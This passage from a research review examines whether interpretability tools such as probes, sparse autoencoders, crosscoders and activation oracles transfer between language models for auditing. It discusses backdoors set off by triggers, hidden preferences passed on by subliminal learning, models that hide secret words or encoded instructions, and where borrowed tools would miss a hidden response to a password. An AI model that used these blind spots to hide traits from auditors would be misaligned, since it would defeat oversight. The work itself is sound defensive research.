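where Δ is the difference of means, Σ the covariance within classes, s the average variance and I the identity matrix. At γ = 1, w points along Δ. As γ approaches 0, the formula comes close to dividing each direction's weight by its variance, which gives great weight to quiet directions in which the classes differ slightly but consistently.

The table gives AUROC for the 12 ordered pairs among two Qwen and two Gemma models. The last column is for logistic regression, a standard classifier, with settings tuned on the source model.

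| Task | γ = 0.001, native | γ = 0.001, transferred | Difference of means, native | Difference of means, transferred | Tuned classifier, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Unsafe or only unsafe-sounding | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| True statements | 0.853 | 0.602 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Hard mathematics | 0.736 | 0.608 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

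The plain probe lost the least performance in transfer on every task. AUROC understates how much this difference matters for alarms. Across all 30 pairs, with thresholds set to flag 5 per cent of the safe prompts that sound unsafe, the transferred plain probe caught 81 per cent of the unsafe prompts and the tuned classifier caught 51 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that different models' activations match more closely along the directions in which they vary most. Alpman and Altun identified the directions in which the source model's activations vary within each class, then checked how well the translated activations tracked them on new prompts. Higher-variance directions matched better in all 120 combinations of model pair and task.

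But much of the problem with the tuned probes arises before any transfer. Alpman and Altun split the training examples in half and built a probe on each half. The two probes from the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.97 at γ = 1, but only 0.08 to 0.18 at γ = 0.3. A probe that changes this much with its training sample can't be expected to match anything in another model.

The plain probe's advantage did not clearly shrink on any of the four tasks as the training set grew, although Alpman and Altun had predicted that it would. With γ fixed at 0.1, going from 30 to 300 labelled statements raised the native AUROC for true statements from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. The probe had evidently learned more that was specific to the source model. Three hundred is still a small training set, so the pattern might change with thousands of statements.

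The advice to use plain probes has an exception. When probes for planted instructions were trained on one dataset and tested on another, logistic regression transferred better than the difference of means, at 0.835 against 0.781. Choosing the probe that scores highest on the source model is still a poor rule.

### Nearly perpendicular probes can rank equally well

For hard and easy mathematics problems, the transferred probe and the native probe had a cosine of about 0.13, an angle of more than 80 degrees. The transferred probe still kept about 95 per cent of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. Under Tsatsos's rule for round clouds of activations, it would have kept 13 per cent of the separation and had an AUROC of 0.54, but its measured AUROC was 0.78.

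The rule fails because real activations are not round. Suppose the target model records difficulty twice. Hard problems exceed easy ones by 8 on the first number, which has a standard deviation of 8 within each class, and by 1 on the second, which has a standard deviation of 1. The two vary independently. The difference of means is (8, 1), so that is the native probe. Say the transferred probe has lost the first number entirely and has weights (0, 1). Then

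cosine = 1 / √65 = 0.12

native separation = (8 × 8 + 1 × 1) / √(64² + 1²) = 1.02

transferred separation = 1 / 1 = 1.00

The native probe has an AUROC of 0.764 and the transferred probe 0.760, so the transferred probe retains 99 per cent of the native probe's AUROC. Hard and easy problems are much closer together along the transferred probe's direction than along the native probe's, but the noise is also smaller by almost the same factor.

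Two such probes rank equally well on average but make different mistakes, so an auditor who has studied the native probe's blind spots can't assume that the borrowed one shares them. In the real result, the borrowed probe reached 95 per cent of the native probe's performance, but that performance was weak, at only 0.79 on a test set of 108 problems.

A lower cosine with the native probe doesn't reliably mean worse transfer either. When Alpman and Altun increased the number of anchors from 600 to 20,000, the ridge map's cosine fell from 0.12 to 0.09 while its AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.87. They cite the rotation's higher cosine as evidence for the shrinkage mechanism, but because cosine can fall while transfer improves, this is weaker evidence than the comparison of anchor texts.

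### Putting translated activations to work

A probe only has to read a translated activation, while steering and tests that swap activations need the target model to compute something sensible from it. Even within a single model, probing and steering may work best with different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in each the best probe differed from the best steering direction. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means.

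Alpman and Altun studied only reading because preliminary attempts to write rotated activations or probe weights back into the target model had failed their criteria. Zhang and Xin (2026) report a similar failure in detail in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They tested whether Pythia-160M could pass its intermediate reasoning to Pythia-410M. The models share a tokenizer, so every token has a counterpart. A linear map from layer 8 of the smaller model to layer 16 of the larger produced vectors whose cosine similarity to the larger model's real activations averaged 0.97. Both models read the same 396 questions, each of which required combining several facts, and Zhang and Xin counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

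| What Pythia-410M worked with at layer 16 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own activations | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus 0.01 times the translated ones | 9.3% |
| A blend with a weight of 0.3 on the translated ones | 4.9% |
| Translated activations, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated activations as they came | 0.3% |
| Translated activations from a different question | 0.5–0.6% |
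| Random vectors of the normal length | 0% |

Putting the model's own activations back changed nothing, so the procedure itself was harmless. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short because Zhang and Xin had trained the map on vectors scaled to length one. Correcting the length barely improved the answers, because the remaining errors in direction were enough to ruin them.

The failure to help is much less informative than the damage. Adding 0.01 times a vector changes the activation by about 1 per cent at most, so a result near the baseline is unsurprising. The larger model could already see the whole question, and the smaller one may have had nothing useful to add. When the smaller model passed on what it knew as text, the larger model answered 8.3 per cent of the questions. The study can't show that translated activations are useless in general, because this baseline was so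 weak and it tested only one pair of models at one depth.

It does show that a cosine of 0.97 guarantees little. That cosine leaves an error about a quarter as long as the activation. Activations for different texts can also share a large common part, and reproducing that part raises a map's cosine whatever the question was. This may have happened here, because translated activations from the right question did better than those from a wrong one by only about one answer in 396.

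Another small study found that model pairs with equally good translations can behave differently. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained neural maps for three pairs of models. In each pair, the translated activation was closest to the target's own activation for the same question for 45 to 50 per cent of 20 questions. Cárdenas Piepereit then put translated activations into the target while it continued a neutral prompt, and checked whether the resulting text was closest to the source's question. This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and in none when the activation came from a wrong question. It never worked in either pair with Mistral-7B as the target. Even the successful matches were loose, as when the activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a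 triangle.

### Facts that do carry over

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* gives a more encouraging result, though its main models have only 125 million parameters. The experiment used a rotation fitted on whole sentences and their translations, without refitting it for the new task. The English model read a prompt such as "The capital of France is". At every layer from a chosen starting point to the last, the English model's rotated activation at the country's name replaced the German model's activation at the name of a different country.

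A trial succeeded if the swap made the new country's capital more likely. English activations succeeded in 66 to 85 per cent of trials, depending on the target language. The target model's own activations for the new country succeeded in 76 to 98 per cent. Random activations with the right average and spread stayed near 50 per cent, and English activations without the rotation fell below that.

This is an easier test than Cheng and colleagues' swaps, which counted only if the model gave the new answer. The starting layer for each language was also the one that worked best. With the start fixed at layer 2, the success rate for German capitals was 80 per cent. The same setting gave these results for other facts, still moving from English to German:

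| Fact | Target's own activation | Rotated English activation | Random activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| City to country | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Country to continent | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Landmark to city | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Work to author | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Work to composer | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Invention to inventor | 55% | 70% | 39% |

The random rate varies so much that a success rate's difference from it is more informative than the success rate alone. The rotated activation succeeded more often than the random rate for all seven facts, though the last three rows are based on only 56 to 132 pairs each. The unconstrained linear map had the lower error but failed here. It produced activations so large that both capitals became more likely, and the old capital's probability often increased more.

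Several differences could explain why this worked and the Pythia test did not. The language study replaced the activation at only one word, while Zhang and Xin replaced the activations across the whole prompt. The language study also transferred one well-known fact rather than a stage of reasoning, used a map that preserves lengths, and used a less strict criterion for success. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

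The rotation also left a very large error, which at a middle layer was 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target model's own activations for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. But 88 to 93 per cent of that error lay outside the ten directions in which the target's activations were strongest. The paper suggests that the target makes little use of the directions where the error collects, so the facts still transfer. An auditor could still miss a rare or concealed trait if it lay in those directions.

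### Which measurements predict transfer?

A closer fit on ordinary text does not make a tool transfer better, as the comparison of maps shows, and overall similarity scores can be misleading. Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, a model of a different design, before and after training. CKA was about 0.81 for the untrained networks, which had learned nothing, and about 0.01 for the trained ones. A Procrustes score also wrongly indicated that the untrained networks were more similar. Nearest-neighbour overlap was correctly higher for the trained networks, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the untrained ones, at 0.05 to 0.06. The comparison used only a few dozen words, so chance could have inflated CKA, and a handful of extreme values probably lowered the CKA of the trained networks.

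A more specific measurement also failed to predict how well probes transfer. Alpman and Altun first suspected that probes transfer badly when much of their weight lies outside the main directions of the anchor texts. But the share of a probe's weight inside those directions had a correlation of only 0.01 with how much performance the probe retained on the four main tasks.

The separation between the two classes in the transferred scores, measured on the audited prompts, did track AUROC across their maps. At 20,000 anchors, the separation was 2.17 for the rotation and 1.78 to 2.03 for the alternatives. Measuring it requires labelled cases and amounts to testing the probe, so it is hardly a prediction.

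An auditor without labels can still run prompts like the audited ones through both models and check whether the transferred probe's scores on the target follow the original probe's scores on the source. This check counts only errors in directions the probe uses, and its texts vary in the relevant way. The result with task-specific anchors suggests it would be more informative than any score computed on general text. However, it can't show whether the two models behave alike, so a probe for a behavioural property still needs labels from the target. It also can't show that a translated activation will work inside the target. The only dependable way to measure that so far is to insert the activation and compare its effect with the effects of the target's own activations and random ones.

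## Do individual features match across models?

For a probe trained on one model to work on another, one direction in the target model must play roughly the same role as one direction in the source. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), this must hold for tens of thousands of directions, and their labels must remain accurate too. Matching features between two SAEs works badly even when both are trained on the same model, so training an SAE on each model and pairing up their features, the obvious test for shared features, is unreliable.

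### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. An SAE's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which detect features, and once on the decoder directions, which are used to reconstruct the activations. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

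Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42 per cent of them, and two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared 30 per cent. Adding more SAEs helped little. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE detected fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

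These figures limit what a comparison of separately trained SAEs can show. If two SAEs for one model share 30 or 40 per cent of their features, finding the same share between two models is no evidence that the models differ. Shared seeds can cause the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all of its public Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so matches among those SAEs may overstate how well features reproduce.

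The ceiling depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and the older design that penalises the sum of feature strengths. Their main results came from TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each token. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. Their score averages the correlations between paired features, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted features that passed a threshold, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

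The amount of training data also affects how many features match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met a strict matching rule rose from 2 per cent with 5 million activations to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so an SAE can rebuild activations well with largely different features. They also prove that two SAEs will agree as the amount of data approaches infinity, provided that training finds the best dictionary and only one exists. If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data may not make the SAEs agree.

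There is some evidence that features often match as a group even when they don't match individually. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Under a loose matching rule that compared only decoder directions, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs on average, and most features reappeared in nearly all runs or almost none. The unstable features were hard to reproduce individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Ghosh and colleagues note that Michael Lan and others found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models.

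Three features are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has them along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The features in each set are perpendicular unit vectors, and both sets span the same space. But the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, so a matching test at the 0.7 threshold would find no matches.

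Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter less to the model. Removing them did less damage to reconstruction and prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features, and tended to detect surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because the trigger of a hidden behaviour may be a rare string of characters.

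### Moving a dictionary to a larger model

An auditor can avoid pairing up separate dictionaries by moving an existing one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with two affine maps, each a linear map plus a constant. One turns the smaller model's activation x into an estimate of the larger model's, and the other turns the larger model's activation y into an estimate of the smaller one's:

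up(x) = xP + p

down(y) = yQ + q

They fitted both maps on general web text and added a penalty whenever mapping an activation up and back down, or down and back up, did not return the original.

The smaller model's SAE rebuilds x as

σ(xE + e)F + f

where E and F are the encoder and decoder matrices, e and f are constants, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. To use it on the larger model, the auditor maps y down, applies the SAE and maps the result back up:

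[σ((yQ + q)E + e)F + f]P + p

Multiplying out the brackets gives another SAE, which runs directly on the larger model:

new encoder = QE, with constant qE + e

new decoder = FP, with constant fP + p

Every feature keeps its place in the list, so it also keeps the label it was given on the smaller model. The table shows how well the SAEs worked before the move and after it, with no further training.

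| Smaller and larger model | Variance unexplained, before | Variance unexplained, after | Rise in prediction loss, before | Rise in prediction loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The prediction loss is measured by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. For Gemma-2-9B, a rise of 0.85 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.3. The moved SAE evidently captures much of what the larger model represents, but it leaves twice as much unexplained as it did on its own model. These pairs are also easy cases, because both models have the same tokenizer and training data.

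Some of the loss is unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so the moved SAE can read and write in at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. If the larger model stores something only in the remaining 1,280, none of the moved features will respond to it.

Chen and colleagues had more success using the moved SAE as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90 per cent of variance explained with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than an SAE started from random weights, even counting the computation needed to fit the maps. This saves work only if the smaller model's SAE already exists. By their estimates, a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for Pythia-70M and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for Pythia-160M, so training the small SAE to halve the computation for the large one would use more than it saved. The method also requires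 many activations from the target model, which an outside auditor may not have. Training also changes the features, though less than it does from a random start, so the auditor would have to recheck the old labels.

### Which features survive the move?

Chen and colleagues compared structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, with semantic features, such as one for food. They had a language model write five variants of each sentence with the same structure but different content. They classified a feature as structural if it was active in the original and all five variants, and as semantic otherwise. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction in GPT-2 small matched its contribution in GPT-2 medium after they moved it there.

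Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features included many of the best matches and many of the worst. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. Since auditors usually care more about meaning than structure, the average quality of a transferred SAE is a poor guide to whether the feature they need has transferred well. The division into structural and semantic features is rough, though, because it depends on how thoroughly the variants changed a sentence's content.

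A feature that keeps its function when transferred to another model may also gain a new one. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head by making the head attend to the first token. Chen and colleagues found that the feature did the same after they transferred it to GPT-2 medium, but that it also had the opposite effect there, which they could not explain.

Their steering experiment shows a similar split. For each of 20 European languages, they built the usual difference-of-means vector, with English as the contrast, and used it to steer the model's replies to 163 English prompts. The table shows the percentage of replies in the intended language for some of the 20.

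| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues divided each transferred vector's success rate by the native vector's, capping the result at 1, and found that most values lay near 0 or 1. Some of the values near 1 came from comparison with a weak native vector. Gemma-2-9B's own vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese worked less than 10 per cent of the time, while the transferred ones worked 53 to 69 per cent. The vectors for Swedish and Greek transferred partially.

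The failures may come from the maps rather than from differences in how the models represent these languages. Each Gemma model's own vector produced Greek replies at least 85 per cent of the time, so both have a usable direction for Greek. Transfer worked best for languages that were common in OpenWebText, the mostly English collection on which Chen and colleagues fitted their maps. That collection may have contained too little Greek for the maps to handle it well. Alpman and Altun's success with anchor texts from the right domain suggests that adding Greek texts would help, although Chen and colleagues did not try it. They suspected a similar cause when vectors for following formatting instructions transferred poorly, since the texts used to fit the maps lacked the special markers that structure a chat.

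### Steering vectors across families

The best evidence that individual directions match across model families comes from Murphy and Brostow, who used a rotation to move word directions from one model to another. They also checked the side effects on other words. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Over 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they compared a rotated vector's effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the target model's own vector. The correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. When they shuffled the words before fitting the rotation, it was about zero or below.

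Murphy and Brostow also translated directions from text-only models into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added a translated "elephant minus dog" vector to the left half of an image showing two dogs, the model's answer was an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, such swaps worked 92 per cent of the time.

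Words are a favourable case for matching. Murphy and Brostow used only words that are single tokens in every model, and a language model has to score every token in its vocabulary, so each word was certain to have a direction in both models. A concealed objective may not have one in both. Matching directions can also behave differently. When each model received its own vector for the same word, the side effects in different models correlated at only about 0.45, so an auditor who knows what a direction does in the source model has only a rough idea of what its counterpart will do in the target.

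In 2025, Narmeen Oozeer and others used learned maps to transfer safety steering vectors between models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some vectors made models refuse harmful requests, and others suppressed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. Any chat model is likely to represent refusal, but the backdoor vector could come only from a source model that also had the backdoor, which the researchers had deliberately trained in. The result shows that a vector from one model can counter a known backdoor in another, but it doesn't help an auditor find a backdoor that nobody has identified.

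### Features that only one model has

A crosscoder can look for what two models don't share. It is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once. For each piece of text it computes one list of strengths from the two activations together, and then rebuilds each activation with that model's own set of directions. If a feature has direction a in model A and direction b in model B, its relative norm is

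‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A. Training favours shared features because a feature that helps rebuild two activations reduces the error more than a feature that helps rebuild only one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, countered this tendency by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, 5 per cent of the 131,072 features can read and write only model A's activations, another 5 per cent can read and write only model B's, and the rest can read and write both. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Where the tokenizers split a word differently, their software joined neighbouring tokens until the text matched, then used the activation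 at the last token of each group. This aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts, so mismatched positions, which probably spoiled part of the forum study, should not affect these results.

Qwen's reserved features included one for Chinese political dissent and human rights. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced an answer resembling government propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful one. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism, which made it assert that the United States is superior to other countries. Across 30 prompts for each feature, steering had a strong effect in the feature's own model and almost none in the other.

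A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another censorship feature in the DeepSeek model. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model by training a Qwen3 model further. In GPT-OSS-20B, the crosscoder found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they had not known about this one, so the method can find differences that an auditor didn't think to look for.

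The crosscoder's features also depend on the random seed. The broad censorship feature appeared in all three training runs on Llama and Qwen, American exceptionalism in two, and a feature for the origins of COVID-19 in only one. An auditor would therefore need several runs, and each took about a day on one H100 processor after another day on three to collect the activations. The auditor also has to train a new crosscoder for each target model, and can reuse only the older model, as a baseline for comparison.

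### How exclusive are the exclusive features?

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their design on simulated models that had 51 exclusive concepts each. It recovered more of these concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it also wrongly marked more features as exclusive. Real models come with no list of correct answers, so they devised a test:

1. Fit affine maps between the two models by Chen and colleagues' method, without using the crosscoder.
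2. Translate a feature's direction from its own model into the other.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction at a range of strengths, using three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude rate how similar the resulting behaviour is, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and subtract the rating from 6.

The censorship and exceptionalism features got the top exclusivity score of 5. But so did Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and Django, a tool for building websites. Both models very likely represent all of these last four topics.

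The features reserved for each model also overlapped in subject. Both sets of 6,553 included features for hacking, violence and sexual content. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's reserved features and 351 of Llama's as worth examining, but nearly all of these concerned general safety topics rather than differences between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the reserved features do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen.

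One problem is that a top score shows only that one map failed to transfer the feature. Chen and colleagues' maps failed to transfer the Greek vector from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, so this test would probably have classified Greek as exclusive to the smaller model.

The translation step may also be at fault. Jiralerspong and Bricken's published formula adds the map's constant to each translated direction. Chen and colleagues leave the constant out when they move directions, because it describes where activations are centred, not any one feature. If Jiralerspong and Bricken's software follows their formula, every translated feature pushes the target model partly in the same direction. In three of the five examples they print, on unrelated subjects, the steered Qwen ended up repeating phrases about "the user". Qwen may do that whenever strong steering breaks down its language, but the constant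 could be raising the exclusivity scores.

Jiralerspong and Bricken call the Chinese censorship feature "exclusive" to Qwen because Qwen has a distinct direction for it with no linear counterpart in Llama. They don't suggest that Llama has no information about Chinese censorship.

### The argument from difference

These results bear on a general objection to auditing a model with tools built for another. Auditors look for traits peculiar to the target model, but a map between the models fitted on ordinary text carries what both encode. A tool that relies on this map may therefore miss those traits.

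The second premise has a firm mathematical basis. Let X hold the target's centred activations on the anchor texts and Y the source's. Suppose that the trait uses a direction t in the target that none of the anchor texts activate, so that Xt = 0. The ridge map from target to source is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Because Xt = 0, multiplying t by XᵀX + λI just gives λt. The inverse therefore turns t into t/λ, and

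tᵀW = (Xt)ᵀY / λ = 0

The translated activation stays the same however far the target's activation moves along t, so no tool built on the source can respond to t itself. Adding anchor texts helps only if some of them activate the trait. A full rotation can't send t to zero, but the data don't determine where it sends t.

If some anchor texts do activate the trait, the map will translate t into whatever the source represents on those texts. Suppose an auditor reads Qwen with an SAE from Llama. Texts about Tiananmen Square would activate the censorship direction in Qwen and, presumably, a direction for Chinese politics in Llama, so the map would tend to turn Qwen's censorship direction into Llama's Chinese politics direction. The Llama SAE would then show the subject of the text, but not that Qwen was about to censor its answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not test this, but it follows from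 how such maps are fitted.

The first premise is much less secure. Even if only the target is disposed to show a trait, the trait can draw on concepts that every capable model represents, as sycophancy does. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector for sycophantic behaviour from Llama and found the ten shared crosscoder features whose Llama directions were closest to it. They then averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving closer features more weight. Steering with the result made Qwen flatter the user much as Llama had under the original vector. Vectors for "evil" and "hallucinating" behaviour also transferred. A source model can supply such a vector as long as it can represent the behaviour, even if it isn't sycophantic or malicious by default.

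The evidence for this transfer consists of sample replies, with no success rates and no comparison with vectors derived from Qwen itself. The feature labels might also be of little use to an auditor. The feature closest to the sycophancy vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with it and concerned emotional, first-person language about narcissistic personalities. The two closest to the hallucination vector concerned formal writing and corporate or legal language. Steering worked because ten features together approximated the trait, but someone reading their labels would hardly have guessed that the trait was hallucination.

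AuditBench offers more systematic support, since an older SAE helped expose a distrust of AI regulation that had been newly trained into a model. The objection is therefore strongest for traits that need a new representation, such as a response to an arbitrary password, and weakest for familiar faults such as flattery. If an auditor finds nothing with a borrowed SAE, that is some evidence that the model lacks familiar faults, but very little evidence that it has no hidden response to a password.

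### Evidence from subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and others gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", which began as a copy of the same base model, on those numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning. It mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, which seems at first to strengthen the objection.

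Cloud and others also proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared base matters. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the texts are about. The numbers seem to have carried a signal that depended on the shared starting weights, so an unrelated model could not pick it up.

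This is good evidence that models have structure that only their close relatives share, but it is weaker evidence about auditing, because a tool borrowed from another model is applied to the student's activations, not to the numbers. By the time of the audit, the student has a preference about owls, and every language model represents owls. Even if the trait was transmitted in a way that depends on the base model, the student may store it in a form that a tool from another model could read.

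The restriction to a shared base is also less general than it first appeared. In 2026, Andrew Draganov and others passed hidden preferences between different models using ordinary written answers instead of numbers, even after another model had paraphrased every answer. The signal was presumably at least partly in the meaning of the answers, which models share, and not only in quirks of the teacher's weights.

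Models trained in this way would make a good test of the argument from difference, because the auditor couldn't discover the trait by searching the training data. Researchers could fit a map between an unrelated source and the student on ordinary text, move the source's SAE across, and compare its results with those of the student's own SAE. If they could find the preference for owls with the borrowed SAE but not an arbitrary password, the argument would apply only to traits that need a new representation. If they could find neither, the borrowed SAE would be unreliable even for familiar concepts.

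## Can one model describe another's activations in words?

An activation verbaliser describes activations in sentences, so the auditor doesn't have to work out which sparse autoencoder features add up to a trait. Most of the evidence comes from verbalisers that started as copies of a model and read either that model or a fine-tuned version of it. In 2026, researchers also got a Qwen model to answer questions about activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models, but they had to retrain part of the tool for each one.

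### How oracles and autoencoders learn

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on about a million questions with known answers. In about 600,000, the oracle received activations from a short stretch of text and had to produce the words just before or after it. The rest were questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone to take, and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. Training changed only a LoRA adapter added to the oracle's weights.

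The software rescales every activation before adding it, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. One oracle can therefore accept activations from several depths, or the difference between two activations, without the auditor adjusting anything.

Nobody has to supply correct answers for the main stage of training a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both halves, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, on descriptions written by another language model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor's estimate ĥ is close to the original activation h:

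reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor trains alongside the verbaliser. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, the verbaliser writes eight descriptions of each activation, and training favours the ones that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors.

Descriptions earn this reward for anything that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not an auditor wants to know it. Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the preceding text word for word would also score well. In their runs, reconstruction improved throughout the 500 rounds, but after the first 100 the descriptions got worse at revealing when a book was written and at mentioning a plausible method for a mathematics problem. The descriptions also contained many false claims, which Bazzani and Mossing reduced by adding a short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones.

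*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares oracles and autoencoders on the same activations. Monitors who read an oracle's answer were somewhat worse at picking the true account from several candidates than monitors who read an autoencoder's description. The two tools' outputs shared only a minority of their concepts, so an auditor who relies on one will miss concepts that appear in the other's output.

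### Reading fine-tuned copies

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on ordinary models and applied them unchanged to copies of those models that had been trained further. The information the oracles had to find never appeared in readable form in the text.

| What the oracle had to find | Model | Oracle's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word in a guessing game | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 21% | 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals |
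| Encoded instructions that the model follows but won't reveal | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52% for the best earlier tool that reads internals |
| Subject of the harmful advice a model had learned to give | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for an earlier tool that needed tuning |
| Favourite foods, sports and so on of invented people | Three open models | about 14% | about 5% for an oracle before training |

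A score of 2 out of 5 in the third row means that an AI investigator using the oracle could identify the subject, such as risky financial advice, but not detect that anything was wrong with the model. The oracle's input in that test was the difference between the copy's activations and the original's.

The oracle's advantage is partly convenience, since the auditor asks one question, whereas some older methods needed up to four steps tuned to each task. But the oracle named the wrong word, or none, for nearly four out of five secrets in the guessing game, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it answers even when its confidence is low. The best method that needs no activations was to have the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks and did worse on the third.

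A natural language autoencoder can also describe the activations of fine-tuned copies of the model it was trained on. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (September 2026) fine-tuned three copies each of four models, ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then ran the original models' public verbalisers on these 12 copies without training the verbalisers further. Depending on the copy, 14 to 27 per cent of the descriptions contained the secret word. This result was far from guaranteed, because many frozen probes fail after LoRA fine-tuning.

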